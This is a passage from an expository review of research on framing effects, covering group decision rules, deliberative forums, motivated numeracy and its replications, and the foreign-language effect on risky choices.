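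Discussion changed how people explained their choices. Individuals wrote about helping or saving people about twice as often in the gain frame as in the loss frame. When the same people wrote their reasons as a group, this difference disappeared, although their choices still differed between the frames as much as before. Mentioning certainty in the written reasons did predict a group's choice. Of the 22 groups that never mentioned it, 20 gambled, compared with 3 of the 12 that did. The groups wrote their reasons after deciding, however, so this pattern is probably due in part to groups justifying their choices.

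### Counting votes

These results are easier to reconcile with a model of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. The simplest one that Kerr and colleagues discuss is majority rule, in which the group adopts whatever most members favored at the start. If each member of a group of three has a probability p of favoring the gamble, the group gambles when at least two of them do:

P(group gambles) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

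The table applies this to the 1981 disease problem, to Kühberger's imagined experiment in which most people gamble under both wordings, and to an invented case in which nearly everyone does. All members of a group have read the same wording.

| Case | Individuals who gamble, gain / loss | FE, individuals (points) | Groups that gamble, gain / loss | FE, groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, 1981 | 28% / 78% | 50 | 19.1% / 87.6% | 68.5 |
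| Kühberger's example | 66.7% / 90% | 23.3 | 74.1% / 97.2% | 23.1 |
| Strong taste for gambling | 80% / 95% | 15 | 89.6% / 99.3% | 9.7 |

Under majority rule, an option that most individuals favor wins in an even larger share of groups. When the two frames put most people on opposite sides, as in 1981, the framing effect is therefore larger for groups than for individuals. When most people make the same choice under both frames, an even larger share of groups makes that choice, and the effect can shrink. In groups of three, a small framing effect is multiplied by about 6p(1 − p), where p is the share of individuals choosing a given option, so the effect grows when p is between about 21% and 79%. The pattern is stronger in larger groups, and in groups of five the 1981 effect would be 79 points.

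The same rule reduces the framing effect when group members have read different frames. If half the groups of three have two gain-frame readers and one loss-frame reader, and the other half have the reverse, the 1981 percentages imply that 39% of the mostly gain-frame groups and 70% of the mostly loss-frame groups would gamble. If each group's decision counts as the choice of all its members, 50% of gain-frame readers and 60% of loss-frame readers gamble. The framing effect falls from 50 percentage points to 10, even though the model assumes that members do not change one another's minds.

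Real groups can do better than a vote count if one member shows the others their mistake. Groups tend to do well on problems whose solution is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it. Milch and colleagues argue that the disease problem is one of these, since any member can point out that the two descriptions match. But knowing that they match doesn't settle which program to choose, so members may agree about the arithmetic and still go with the majority.

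A mixed group also benefits from the second frame only if someone brings it up. Milch and colleagues cite experiments in which group members each held a different piece of the relevant information and often failed to mention what only they knew. Someone who has read a different article from everyone else also has information the others lack, and may not mention it.

It is less clear whether people should make up their minds before they meet. People are usually advised to prepare, but they may then defend the choice they arrived with. Preparation made no reliable difference in the West Nile problem, but it did in a task where groups chose between money now and more money in three months. People are usually less patient when the choice is presented as delaying a payment than as speeding one up. Groups that had not considered the choice beforehand showed the opposite pattern. When offered $65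 today, they were on average willing to wait three months for roughly a dollar more, while individuals wanted about $11 more. But there were only 15 such groups, and Milch and colleagues acknowledge that the task's two versions were not strictly the same choice.

### The organizers' frame

Citizens' assemblies and similar forums try to create good conditions for discussion. Organizers recruit ordinary people (often by lottery), give them reading material, let them question experts, and ask them for recommendations on a public issue.

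Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects*, see such forums as a possible remedy for frames that settle an issue before people have considered the alternatives. They argue that a well-designed forum can lead people to consider those alternatives. Mauro Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, is more concerned with frames inside the forum. Somebody has to define the issue before it can be discussed, and if that definition is one-sided, the forum can give authority to a conclusion that the organizers' choices helped produce. Both can be right, since a forum might free people from the frames of party politics but expose them to the organizers' frame.

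An assembly is given its question before discussion begins. If the question is "How should the city pay for a new stadium?", the assembly will probably recommend a tax, a bond or a ticket charge. Members who think the city shouldn't build a stadium have to challenge their instructions before they can make their case.

Reading material has a subtler influence. A lottery can produce a group mixed by age, income and politics, but everyone in it reads the same booklet, so in that respect the group resembles Yaniv's uniform groups more than his mixed ones. Members also bring their own frames, and on a familiar issue such as immigration these may be enough to offset an unbalanced text. On a less familiar issue such as the regulation of gene editing, most people arrive with little to say against the booklet, so its emphasis is likely to influence them more.

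Choosing experts is difficult even for well-intentioned organizers. If they invite one expert from each side, members may overestimate how divided the experts are, as people did in Koehler's study of false balance. If they invite experts in proportion to opinion in the field, a minority position may get only one speaker out of ten, and its arguments may seem weaker than they are. Even a fair panel represents only the disciplines that the organizers thought relevant. Ten economists, for example, may disagree about a carbon tax but all discuss it as a question of cost.

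Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012), in *Framing for Democracy*, tested how reading material affected eight discussions of immigration among 76 students. Half the groups used a guide that set out two opposing sides, as news reports often do. The others used a guide that set out three approaches, each with advantages and drawbacks. The same moderator ran every session, did not know the study's purpose, and did little beyond making sure everyone could speak.

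Students given the two-sided guide, even those with no experience of organized deliberation, spent much of their time criticizing the guide instead of discussing immigration. Those with the most experience worried about how such framing would affect the general public. People can evidently notice a frame and object to it, at least when it is as familiar as a partisan debate. But the three-approach guide also framed the issue, and readers may have more trouble noticing a frame that looks balanced.

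The study is small, with only one group for some combinations of guide and experience. Kadlec and colleagues also analyzed how people talked rather than what they concluded. To measure framing effects in forums, researchers would need to run many forums in parallel, randomly assign them different booklets, and compare their recommendations. Because members of a forum influence one another, each forum would count as one observation, which would make a convincing test expensive.

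### Thinking alone about the same material

The booklet's influence matters more if people change their minds mostly while reading it. In 2000 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the valuable part of deliberation happens inside each person, and that conversation is useful mainly because it prompts this "deliberation within." In a 2003 case study of a citizens' jury, he and Simon Niemeyer found that attitudes changed most before the jurors began formal deliberation. Esterling, Neblo and Lazer (2011) similarly found that town hall participants gained most of their knowledge while preparing.

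Neither result shows that the meeting was unnecessary. Goodin and Niemeyer had no control group, and the first stage of a forum may change more minds because it comes first. People may also read more carefully because they expect to discuss the material. That care could also strengthen framing effects, since Igou and Bless found larger effects among people who expected to be held accountable for their decisions.

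In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023), Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues directly compared private and public deliberation. They recruited constituents of two U.S. senators in 2017 and included 402 of them in the analysis. All had access to the same information and videos about immigration reform.

- 198 people discussed the issue by text chat in 39 small groups, with a moderator, for 45 minutes to an hour.
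- 102 people went through the same stages alone in an online survey, which made them spend a minimum time on its screens.
- 102 people in a control group could read and watch as much or as little as they liked.

Everyone then answered 41 questions, which the researchers scored from 0 to 1 and sorted into nine categories. Compared with the control group, private deliberation raised scores by an average of 3.3 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 5.2) and public deliberation by 5.8 (4.3 to 7.4). Private deliberation took 10 to 20 minutes and produced about 57% of the gain from public deliberation.

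| Outcome | Gain from private deliberation | Gain from public deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the session | 4 points | 10 points |
| Feeling of having learned or changed one's mind | 5 points | 9 points |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 points | 9 points |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 7 points | 4 points |

Public deliberation's clearest advantages were in how people felt about the session, the issue and their own thinking. The private group did slightly better on factual knowledge, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups did not differ reliably in trust in government or in their sense of political influence. Some of the public group's advantage may come from selection, because people had to turn up at a set time, and 32 who joined a discussion never completed the survey. Minozzi and colleagues weighted the groups to match on age,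 education, political interest and other traits, but the groups may still have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

So private reflection seems to account for much of what people learn in a forum, but less of their enthusiasm for it. *Deliberation and Framing* (2018), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Deliberative Democracy*, similarly argues that people can get much of the benefit of deliberation outside a forum by thinking a message through in relation to what they already know, which psychologists call elaboration.

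The case for private reflection as a way to reduce framing effects depends on whether the reading material is balanced. Someone reading alone will meet the counter-frame in a balanced booklet, but has nobody to raise objections if the booklet is one-sided. Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore, whom Minozzi and colleagues cite in favor of public discussion, argue that people tend to produce arguments for their own side, and that this bias can lead to good group decisions when members disagree, because they challenge one another. Their argument gives no reason to expect the same benefit in groups that agree from the start.

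Minozzi and colleagues didn't test framing, and their design couldn't have detected a framing effect. Everyone received the same guide, which presented immigration reform as a choice between a path to citizenship, border security and employment regulation. If that selection of options pushed opinion in one direction, it could have done so in all three groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. An experiment that gave half of each group a different guide could show whether talking weakened the guide's influence more than thinking alone did.

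## Reflective people and frames that suit their politics

The disease problem is not a partisan issue. When people judge a carbon tax or a gun law, their answer can put them at odds with people they care about. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that people then use their reasoning skills to defend their group's view.

Kahan and colleagues base their argument on incentives. One citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but a citizen who disagrees with their own side can lose the trust of friends, and sometimes work. People therefore benefit more from agreeing with their side than from being right, and those who reason well are better at finding support for what their side believes. Kahan and colleagues call this identity-protective cognition. They expect it only on the few factual questions where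 a person's answer has come to signal which group they belong to. Americans don't split by party, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

If the argument also holds for framing, reflective people should make more of a frame that suits their side and put up more resistance to one that doesn't. Suppose that a label repels Republicans but not Democrats. The hypothesis then predicts that

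FE(Republicans) − FE(Democrats)

is larger among reflective people than among unreflective ones. This is a three-way interaction, because the size of the framing effect depends on political identity, and how much it depends on identity varies with reflection. Most of the relevant experiments cover only two of the three factors.

### A tax or an offset

In 2010 David Hardisty, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber published three experiments on framing and identity. They asked Americans to choose between pairs of identical products, one of which cost more because its price included a charge for carbon emissions. A flight from New York to Los Angeles, for example, cost $345 without the charge and $352 with it. Half the participants read that the charge was a carbon tax, and the other half read that it was a carbon offset.

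| Party | Experiment 1: chose the dearer product, offset / tax | FE (points) | Experiment 2: chose the dearer flight, offset / tax | FE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% / 50% | 6 | 64% / 62% | 2 |
| Independents | 49% / 28% | 21 | 63% / 37% | 26 |
| Republicans | 53% / 13% | 40 | 58% / 26% | 32 |

The parties barely differed when the charge was called an offset. In the first experiment, the two versions also gave slightly different reasons for the charge, but in the second only that word changed.

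The second experiment, with 337 people in the analysis, also recorded participants' thoughts before they chose. As query theory predicts, the label influenced which reasons came first. Republicans who read "tax" tended to begin with reasons for the cheaper ticket, and they listed fewer reasons for the more expensive one. Accounting for the order and balance of thoughts reduced the estimated effect of party under the tax label by a little over a quarter. The label didn't reliably affect the mood people reported. Listing their thoughts evidently didn't eliminate Republicans' framing effect, which was still 32 points.

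In the third experiment, Hardisty and his colleagues told people which side to argue first. Party differences under the tax label appeared when people began with the side that came naturally to them and disappeared when they began with the other side. But only 46% of the Republicans told to begin with reasons for paying the tax did so. The main analysis left out those who did not, and the Republicans who complied were probably the ones who minded a carbon tax least. There were also few of them, about nine if a quarter of the 316 participants were Republicans, as in the first experiment, and the four conditions were equal in size.

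So political identity can determine whether a label has any effect. But the experiments didn't compare reflective Republicans with unreflective ones, and a dislike of the word "tax" would be enough to explain the results, even if no one was defending a group.

### Reading data about guns

The best-known evidence on reflection comes from the experiment by Kahan and colleagues. They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy and then a table of results from an invented study. One version concerned a skin cream:

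| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants saw the counts but not the percentages, and had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. Two shortcuts wrongly suggest that the cream worked. Far more cream users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more cream users than non-users got better (223 against 107). Only comparing the rates shows that the cream did harm. For other participants, Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, so the same numbers showed that the cream worked.

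Two other versions replaced the patients and rashes with cities and crime. Some of the cities had banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the headings again determined whether the ban appeared to reduce or increase crime. Each person saw one of the four tables.

Most people (59%) got their table wrong. With the skin cream, numerate people did better, and politics made no difference. With the gun ban, people were more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was 25 percentage points among people with three correct answers on the numeracy test and 45 points among those with seven. Numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer fit people's views. Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people accepted the shortcut when it gave an answer they liked and did the harder calculation when it didn't.

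The 20-point difference between those gaps had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

This experiment is about reading data, not framing. The two gun tables show opposite results, so a careful reader should draw different conclusions from them, whereas two equivalence frames describe the same facts. The experiment is relevant to framing only because it tests whether skilled reasoners use their skill to support their political side.

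### What the replications found

People may misread data that goes against their politics, and numerate people may do this more than others. These two results are easy to confuse, but only the second supports the idea that reasoning skill makes partisanship worse.

Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, gave 746 participants, recruited mainly in Britain, either the skin-cream table or one about whether a stricter immigration policy reduced radicalization. Political outlook influenced how people read the immigration table, but numerate people were no more polarized than the rest. The sample was less than half the planned 1,600, which limited the study's statistical power. It was also not a close replication, because the researchers first asked everyone to spend time researching their topic online.

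Connor and colleagues also list four earlier successes. One was by Kahan and Ellen Peters themselves, with 1,596 people, and another tested 504 Australians on climate change. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results among the independent attempts.

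One of the three is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and four colleagues. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophy paper, lists it among the studies that did not find the effect. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), Strömbäck, Andersson and two colleagues also treat the replication as unsuccessful. Their view deserves the most weight because three of the four worked on the replication.

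Kahan and others have disputed some of the failed replications. A guest post published by his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication, since the study was designed to test a way of reducing bias. Kahan and Peters have also argued that small volunteer samples may not include enough typical partisans.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to address that last objection. They used a nationally representative American panel and checked with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. They tested 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the original study. Each person read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. The numbers in the table were the same as in the original study.

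People were 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them equally whether it did or not. For gun control, the original topic, politics made a difference of 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, the reverse of what Kahan and colleagues reported. That reversal could be due to chance (p = 0.089), but the same figures nearly rule out a sizable effect in the direction they reported.

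This is the strongest single test, and a defender of the claim that skill with numbers increases partisan misreading of data could probably ask for little more than an even larger sample. The misreading itself seems real, but the claim that numerical skill increases it has lost most of its support.

### Firm beliefs instead of loyalty

Where skilled partisans disagree more, the reason may be their existing beliefs about the facts rather than loyalty to a group. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that political identity usually goes along with such beliefs. A table that shows a gun ban failing conflicts with most liberals' politics, but also with what they already believe about gun bans. Even on nonpolitical subjects, people reason differently about evidence that surprises them.

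Bayes' rule shows how far such beliefs can go on their own. Suppose that one reader is 90% sure that gun bans reduce crime and another is only 10% sure. Both see a report, from a source that is right two times in three, that bans increase crime. Their confidence that bans reduce crime should become

- First reader: (0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3) ≈ 82%
- Second reader: (0.1 × 1/3) / (0.1 × 1/3 + 0.9 × 2/3) ≈ 5%

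Both people have become more inclined to believe the report, and by the correct amount, but the first still thinks it is probably wrong and the second is almost certain it is right. An observer who knew only their parties might conclude that each was defending their own party.

Prior beliefs could produce the pattern in Kahan's experiment without any political loyalty. Kahan and colleagues asked what the table showed, not whether gun bans work, so prior beliefs don't justify misreading it. But those beliefs can influence who checks their answer. An accountant re-adds a total that looks wrong, but not one that looks right. If people treat tables the same way, those with the skill to find the right answer will find it more often when the shortcut gives an answer that conflicts with what they believe.

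Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tested this in three studies that took people's earlier factual beliefs into account. Political identity still had a separate effect, but it was no larger among more cognitively sophisticated people. The effect of prior beliefs was fairly consistently larger among them. Stagnaro and colleagues later found no sign, in the largest sample, that either effect was larger among more numerate people. The objection shows that the older evidence was ambiguous, but not that skilled reasoners rely more on what they already believe.

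*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) used a design that comes closer to separating the two. In the first study, 501 Americans rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each rating they saw the word "true" or "false," knowing that this signal was right two times in three, and later rated the statements again. The researchers could then compare what each person believed with what they should have believed. They measured reflection with a seven-question version of the CRT.

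High scorers changed their beliefs more than low scorers after signals that favored their party and less after signals that didn't. In both cases, high scorers were closer to what Bayes' rule prescribes. Most of the error came from low scorers, who gave too little weight to good news for their party and too much to bad news. Without Bayes' rule as a benchmark, these results would make reflective people look more biased.

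The results of the second study fit Kahan's account a little better. People with low CRT scores fell short of the benchmark whichever party the signal favored, and higher scores were associated with a reliable improvement only when the signal favored the person's own party. That resembles a selective use of skill, although the difference was small.

To separate loyalty from belief in a framing experiment, researchers could use an unfamiliar policy. They would first give a random half of each party evidence that the policy works and the other half evidence that it doesn't. Then they would randomly vary which party endorsed it, and finally show each person one of two frames. Party and prior belief would no longer be correlated. Kahan would be right if reflective people responded most to frames that suited their party's position, and the prior-beliefs account would be right if they responded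 most to frames that suited the evidence they had read. One remaining difficulty is that people who trust their party can reasonably treat its endorsement as evidence.

### When parties take sides

Researchers have tested party endorsements and frames together, though without comparing people by how much they reflect. In a 2001 experiment with 464 undergraduates, James Druckman added party positions to the disease problem. The endorsements reduced the preference reversals caused by the gain and loss wording by 25% to 37% because students relied partly on the party, but the endorsements also caused new reversals.

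In 2013 Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested emphasis frames using strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and about legal status for young immigrants. When participants read no endorsements, or read that the parties were not far apart, they tended to follow the stronger argument. When they read that the parties were sharply divided, they followed their own party even if the other side's argument was stronger, and they became more confident in their opinions. A smaller framing effect in a polarized debate may therefore mean that people have stopped weighing the arguments.

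Frames may also just move people back toward their existing politics. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by moving closer to the party they already supported, regardless of the frame's or cue's direction. The response was strongest among poorly informed supporters of the party most associated with the issue.

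This is the opposite of what we would expect from the identity-protective account if knowledge can stand in for reasoning skill, which it does only imperfectly. Well-informed voters in the middle of a campaign may have already settled their views and been unlikely to change them. Druckman and Nelson similarly found that knowledge is associated with firm opinions as well as with susceptibility to frames.

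### How close anyone has come to a direct test

An experiment Kahan published in 2013, described in *Bayesian or biased?*, comes closest to combining description, political identity and reflection. Participants took the CRT and then judged how valid it was as a test of open-minded thinking. Left-leaning participants rated it as more valid if they had read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, while right-leaning participants rated it as more valid if they had read that skeptics do. This split was widest among participants with the highest CRT scores.

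But these two descriptions make opposite factual claims, so they aren't two frames for one fact. High scorers also had another reason for doubt, because someone who accepts climate change and has just found the test easy has a little firsthand evidence against the claim that skeptics do better on it.

*Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (2023) reports a test that varied political motivation instead. Increasing that motivation did not make more reflective people more polarized. Experiments reported in 2025 addressed related questions. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, returned to data tables and tried to reduce bias by making them easier to read. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three experiments in which prior beliefs influenced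 people's ratings of political arguments more than the arguments' quality did. None of these studies tests how responses to equivalent descriptions depend on identity and reflection together.

As a claim about framing, then, the hypothesis has little behind it. Identity clearly affects which frames work on whom, as the carbon charge showed, but the further claim about reflective people rests on an analogy with an experiment that has mostly failed to replicate. It could still be true to some degree, because a direct test would need far more people than most of these studies had. With two frames, two parties and two levels of reflection, N participants form eight groups of N/8. If about half of each group chooses each option, the three-way interaction has a standard error of

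√(8 × 0.25 / (N/8)) = 4/√N

With a sample the size of Stagnaro's, that is about 8 percentage points. The study could reliably detect only an interaction of 23 points or more, which is nearly as large as the whole framing effect in a typical disease problem. Detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 12,500 people answering one question each, or fewer people answering several.

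## Foreign languages and psychological distance

A frame can also have less effect because the problem feels more remote. Reading the problem in a foreign language or deciding for someone else might create this distance. In both cases, people get no new information and see no second frame. If the framing effect still shrinks, they may be reasoning better, or the wording may just be affecting them less.

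### The disease problem in a second language

In *The Foreign-Language Effect*, Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012) gave each student one frame of the disease problem or of a version about jobs. The sure option saved 200,000 of 600,000 lives or jobs. In the first three experiments, they randomly assigned students to read the problem in their native language or in a foreign language they had learned mainly in class. In the fourth, everyone read it in the foreign language.

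| Native language / foreign language | Problem | People (native, foreign) | FE, native (points) | FE, foreign (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English / Japanese | Disease | 61, 60 | 30 | 3 |
| Korean / English | Jobs | 66, 78 | 39 | −3 |
| English / French | Jobs | 50, 53 | 32 | −7 |
| English / Spanish | Jobs | 0, 56 | – | 4 |

In the first experiment, 77% of participants reading in English chose the sure option in the gain frame and 47% in the loss frame. Among those reading in Spanish, the figures were 75% and 71%. The article shows the other percentages only as bars, so the other gaps in the table are estimated from its test statistics, assuming equal numbers of participants read each frame.

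Across the first three experiments, the framing effect was reliably smaller in the foreign language (p < 0.001). Pooling the foreign-language groups gives an effect of about −2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −16 to 12. In the foreign language, the effect may therefore have disappeared or only shrunk to a modest size.

People who didn't read the foreign text might have chosen at random, which would also remove the effect. To check this, Keysar and colleagues gave another 28 students a Spanish version in which the sure option saved only 1,000 jobs and the gamble had a two-thirds chance of saving them all. Only 14% took the sure option, so most of them had not chosen at random. But students could pass this test by comparing the numbers, even if they missed some of the force of "saved" or "lost." Having participants translate the problem afterward provides better evidence,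 because it let the researchers exclude those who had misunderstood it.

### Half the effect remains

*"Piensa" twice* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with larger samples and also used a financial version, in which a company stands to lose 600,000 euros.

| Problem | Native / foreign language | People | Chose sure in native language, gain / loss | Chose sure in foreign language, gain / loss | FE, native / foreign (points) |
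|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Spanish / English | 247 | 68% / 34% | 67% / 50% | 34 / 17 |
| Disease | Arabic / Hebrew | 129 | 76% / 43% | 73% / 63% | 33 / 10 |
| Financial crisis | Spanish / English | 280 | 71% / 56% | 67% / 61% | 15 / 6 |

Overall, the framing effect fell from 26 points to 11. The remaining effect was statistically significant, and its size is consistent with Keysar's results. Both studies are therefore compatible with a foreign language cutting the effect by half or more without removing it.

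Costa and colleagues tested for framing in each language separately. Comparing the languages directly gives a reduction of 15 points with a margin of error of about 15, so the evidence for a reduction is weaker than the table suggests. It is weaker still because everyone in a given Spanish classroom read in the same language. With about 50 students to a room, the Spanish samples for these problems came from only ten or so classrooms. If students of different subjects think differently about risk, some of the apparent effect of language could come from differences between classrooms.

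### Pooled results and later experiments

Most research on foreign languages and decisions concerns moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. In a meta-analysis of 47 experiments, *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, Circi and Russo (2021) concluded that using a foreign language reduces risk aversion, but only nine of the experiments were about risk. They tested whether proficiency changed the size of the effect only for the moral dilemmas, and found that it did not.

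*Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 91 experiments, 79% of them on moral dilemmas, with 13,886 participants in total. The combined odds ratio was 1.34 (95% interval 1.1 to 1.6), where anything above 1 means less biased or more utilitarian choices in the foreign language. If 60% of people gamble in the loss frame in their native language, this ratio implies that about 53% would do so in a foreign one. But results varied widely. Del Maschio and colleagues expect 95% of similar future studies to find odds ratios between 0.29 and 6.11, a range that includes large effects in either direction.

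For framing problems, this odds ratio includes only choices in the loss frame, so it is not a pooled estimate of the framing effect. If a foreign language made people more cautious under both wordings, the odds ratio would rise even if the framing effect stayed the same. Such caution is plausible because Keysar's French readers mostly chose the sure option in both frames, and mental load can have the same effect.

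At least one entry in the meta-analysis is also wrong. For Keysar's Korean students reading in Korean, it lists 27 unbiased choices and 6 biased ones in the loss frame. If 27 of 33 had chosen the sure option in the loss frame, the two frames could not have differed by the 39 points that Keysar and colleagues found. One error among 91 experiments changes the total very little, and this one makes the foreign-language effect look smaller.

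The evidence for publication bias is mixed. The least precise studies tended to report the largest effects, and imprecise studies with no effect or the opposite effect were missing. A test for this asymmetry was not significant, and Del Maschio and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences between the studies. Because the studies differ so much, the test result is only weak evidence against publication bias.

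Their table also includes later experiments with the disease problem. In 2016 Winskel and colleagues found that 64% of Thai students gambled in the loss frame when reading in Thai and 48% when reading in English. Dylman and Champoux-Larsson reported in 2020 that Swedes gambled equally often in Swedish and English (72%), but less often in French (52%, compared with 71% in Swedish). The Swedes rated their English much higher than their French, so the effect may occur only in a language people know less well. But neither meta-analysis found that proficiency mattered.

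The foreign-language effect may also depend on presenting the choice as a story. Korn, Heekeren and Oganian (2018), in *The framing effect in a monetary gambling task is robust*, gave 485 people a gambling task with very little text, and the framing effect persisted when participants switched between languages.

### Emotion, care or comprehension

Keysar and colleagues think the main cause is weaker emotion. People learn their first language among family and friends but often learn a second from a textbook, and swear words and reprimands provoke a smaller physical reaction in the second. A foreign language is also slower and harder to process, which might make people more careful. Or people might understand it less well, so that "saved" and "die" leave similar impressions. All three explanations predict smaller framing effects, but their predictions differ for problems that have a correct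 answer.

| Explanation | Why framing would shrink | Prediction for unemotional problems with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker emotion | The wording provokes less feeling | No change |
| More careful thinking | People check their first reaction | More correct answers |
| Poorer comprehension | The two frames become harder to tell apart | Fewer correct answers |

Costa and colleagues tested this with the Cognitive Reflection Test. Spanish speakers averaged about 0.6 correct answers out of three in Spanish and 0.8 in English, a difference that could easily be due to chance. English speakers averaged 1.0 in both languages. Among the 630 people tested, those using a foreign language were about as likely to give the tempting wrong answers as those using their native language. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* looked at other reasoning errors, including neglect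 of base rates (how common something is to begin with). A 2026 review, *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making*, cites it among several studies in which language made no difference to performance on logical or numerical problems.

These results count against both careful thinking and poor comprehension as explanations. The best evidence for careful thinking comes from another of Costa's tasks, in which 300 students made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery as the odds of the larger prize rose. The safer lottery was worth more on average in the first four pairs, and the riskier one in the last six. Students reading in English chose the more valuable lottery 84% of the time, compared with 80% for those reading in Spanish. Only 12% of the English readers switched back and forth between the two types, compared with 24% of the Spanish readers. The English readers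 evidently understood the task, because in the last pair, which offered a certain 2 euros or a certain 3.85 euros, 5% of them took the smaller sum, compared with 8% of the Spanish readers.

This looks like better reasoning, since it includes choosing the safer lottery when that lottery was worth more. But the classroom problem is worse here, because 300 students at about 50 to a room make roughly six classes, and one class with a good grasp of probability could account for much of the difference.

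Weaker emotion fits most of the results, but neither it nor poor comprehension easily explains what Miozzo and colleagues found in 2020. Their participants were fluent in both Italian and Venetian, a regional language they had spoken since childhood. The two languages provoked similar emotional responses, yet 64% gambled in the loss frame in Italian and 36% in Venetian. Some researchers suggest that each language brings to mind the social norms people learned through it, though it is unclear which norm would apply to the disease problem.

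Keysar and Costa also describe the effect as a reduction in loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. This explanation fits framing less well than it fits bets that combine a possible gain with a possible loss, where Korean students accepted 67% of favorable bets in English and 57% in Korean. In prospect theory's formula, loss aversion is the 2.25 that multiplies every loss, so in the loss frame it applies to both programs. Lowering it to 1.5 changes the sure program's value from −439 to about −293 and the gamble's from −418 to about −279, so the gamble is still the better option. Weaker loss aversion could reduce framing effects only indirectly, for example by making people care less about the difference between the programs and choose less predictably.

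### Deciding for someone else

Costa and colleagues consider construal level theory as another explanation. According to this theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant from them, such as strangers or events next year. Abstract thinking should make surface details like wording less important, so framing effects should shrink when people decide for others, plan for the far future or consider a problem in general terms.

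Costa's data fit this idea poorly. In their version of the theater-ticket problem, students predicted whether a woman who had lost her tickets, or the money for them, would buy new ones. The framing effect was 19 points in Spanish, the students' native language, and 20 in English. Costa and colleagues suggest that a story about someone else had already distanced the students, so the foreign language added little. If so, that distance did not eliminate the framing effect.

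Several experiments have found that people show less loss aversion, or none, when they choose for others. But *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports that recent meta-analyses found an average difference of zero or close to zero between choices for oneself and for others. One estimated a *d* of 0.10, although some studies with high-stakes scenarios found much larger differences. These averages measure differences in how much risk people take, not in the size of the framing effect.

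Mayiwar tested framing directly in four experiments with 1,337 people in Norway, most of whom had jobs that involve deciding for others.

- 271 financial advisors at a trade union considered a pension investment.
- 237 people at a local government organization, mainly leaders, considered layoffs.
- 239 people at a hospital, also mainly leaders, considered layoffs.
- 590 employees and leaders from various organizations considered a salary negotiation.

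Each person decided either for themselves or for a client or colleague, and answered under both frames in random order. In all four experiments, people preferred the risky option more in the loss frame. Deciding for someone else did not consistently change how much risk people took or the size of the framing effect. They also did not report feeling calmer or thinking more analytically when they decided for others.

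Mayiwar's experiments were large enough to detect a reversal of the framing effect, but they could have missed a modest reduction. They also relied on people's own reports of how they had been thinking. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that people can easily overcome framing effects by imagining the decision as someone else's. The effect persisted among the professionals even though they saw both frames, which could have helped them notice the inconsistency.

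Professionals may also have little incentive to resist framing. Mayiwar cites a 2022 finding by Dorison and Heller that people have more trust in decision-makers whose choices are sensitive to frames, and consider them better leaders.

### Smaller effects without better reasoning

The choices in Costa's framing problems can't show whether anyone reasoned past the wording. Suppose that a share c of the foreign-language readers ignored the frame and the rest responded as native readers did. Then

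FE(foreign) = (1 − c) × FE(native)

and 11 = (1 − c) × 26 gives c ≈ 58%. The percentages for each frame fit if these people chose the sure option, which came first on the page, about two thirds of the time. They could be careful thinkers who saw that the two descriptions match and who happen to like certainty. They could equally be people who felt little on reading "die," or who took in the numbers and picked the first reasonable option.

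Evidence from outside framing makes the first possibility, that a foreign language prompts more careful thinking, less likely. More careful thinking should have improved scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but people using a foreign language did no better. Keysar and colleagues interpret their results as a shift toward systematic thinking, but they observed that choices no longer depended on the frame, and systematic thinking would have other effects too. The foreign-language effect is therefore better evidence that framing effects can shrink without better reasoning than that deliberation reduces them.

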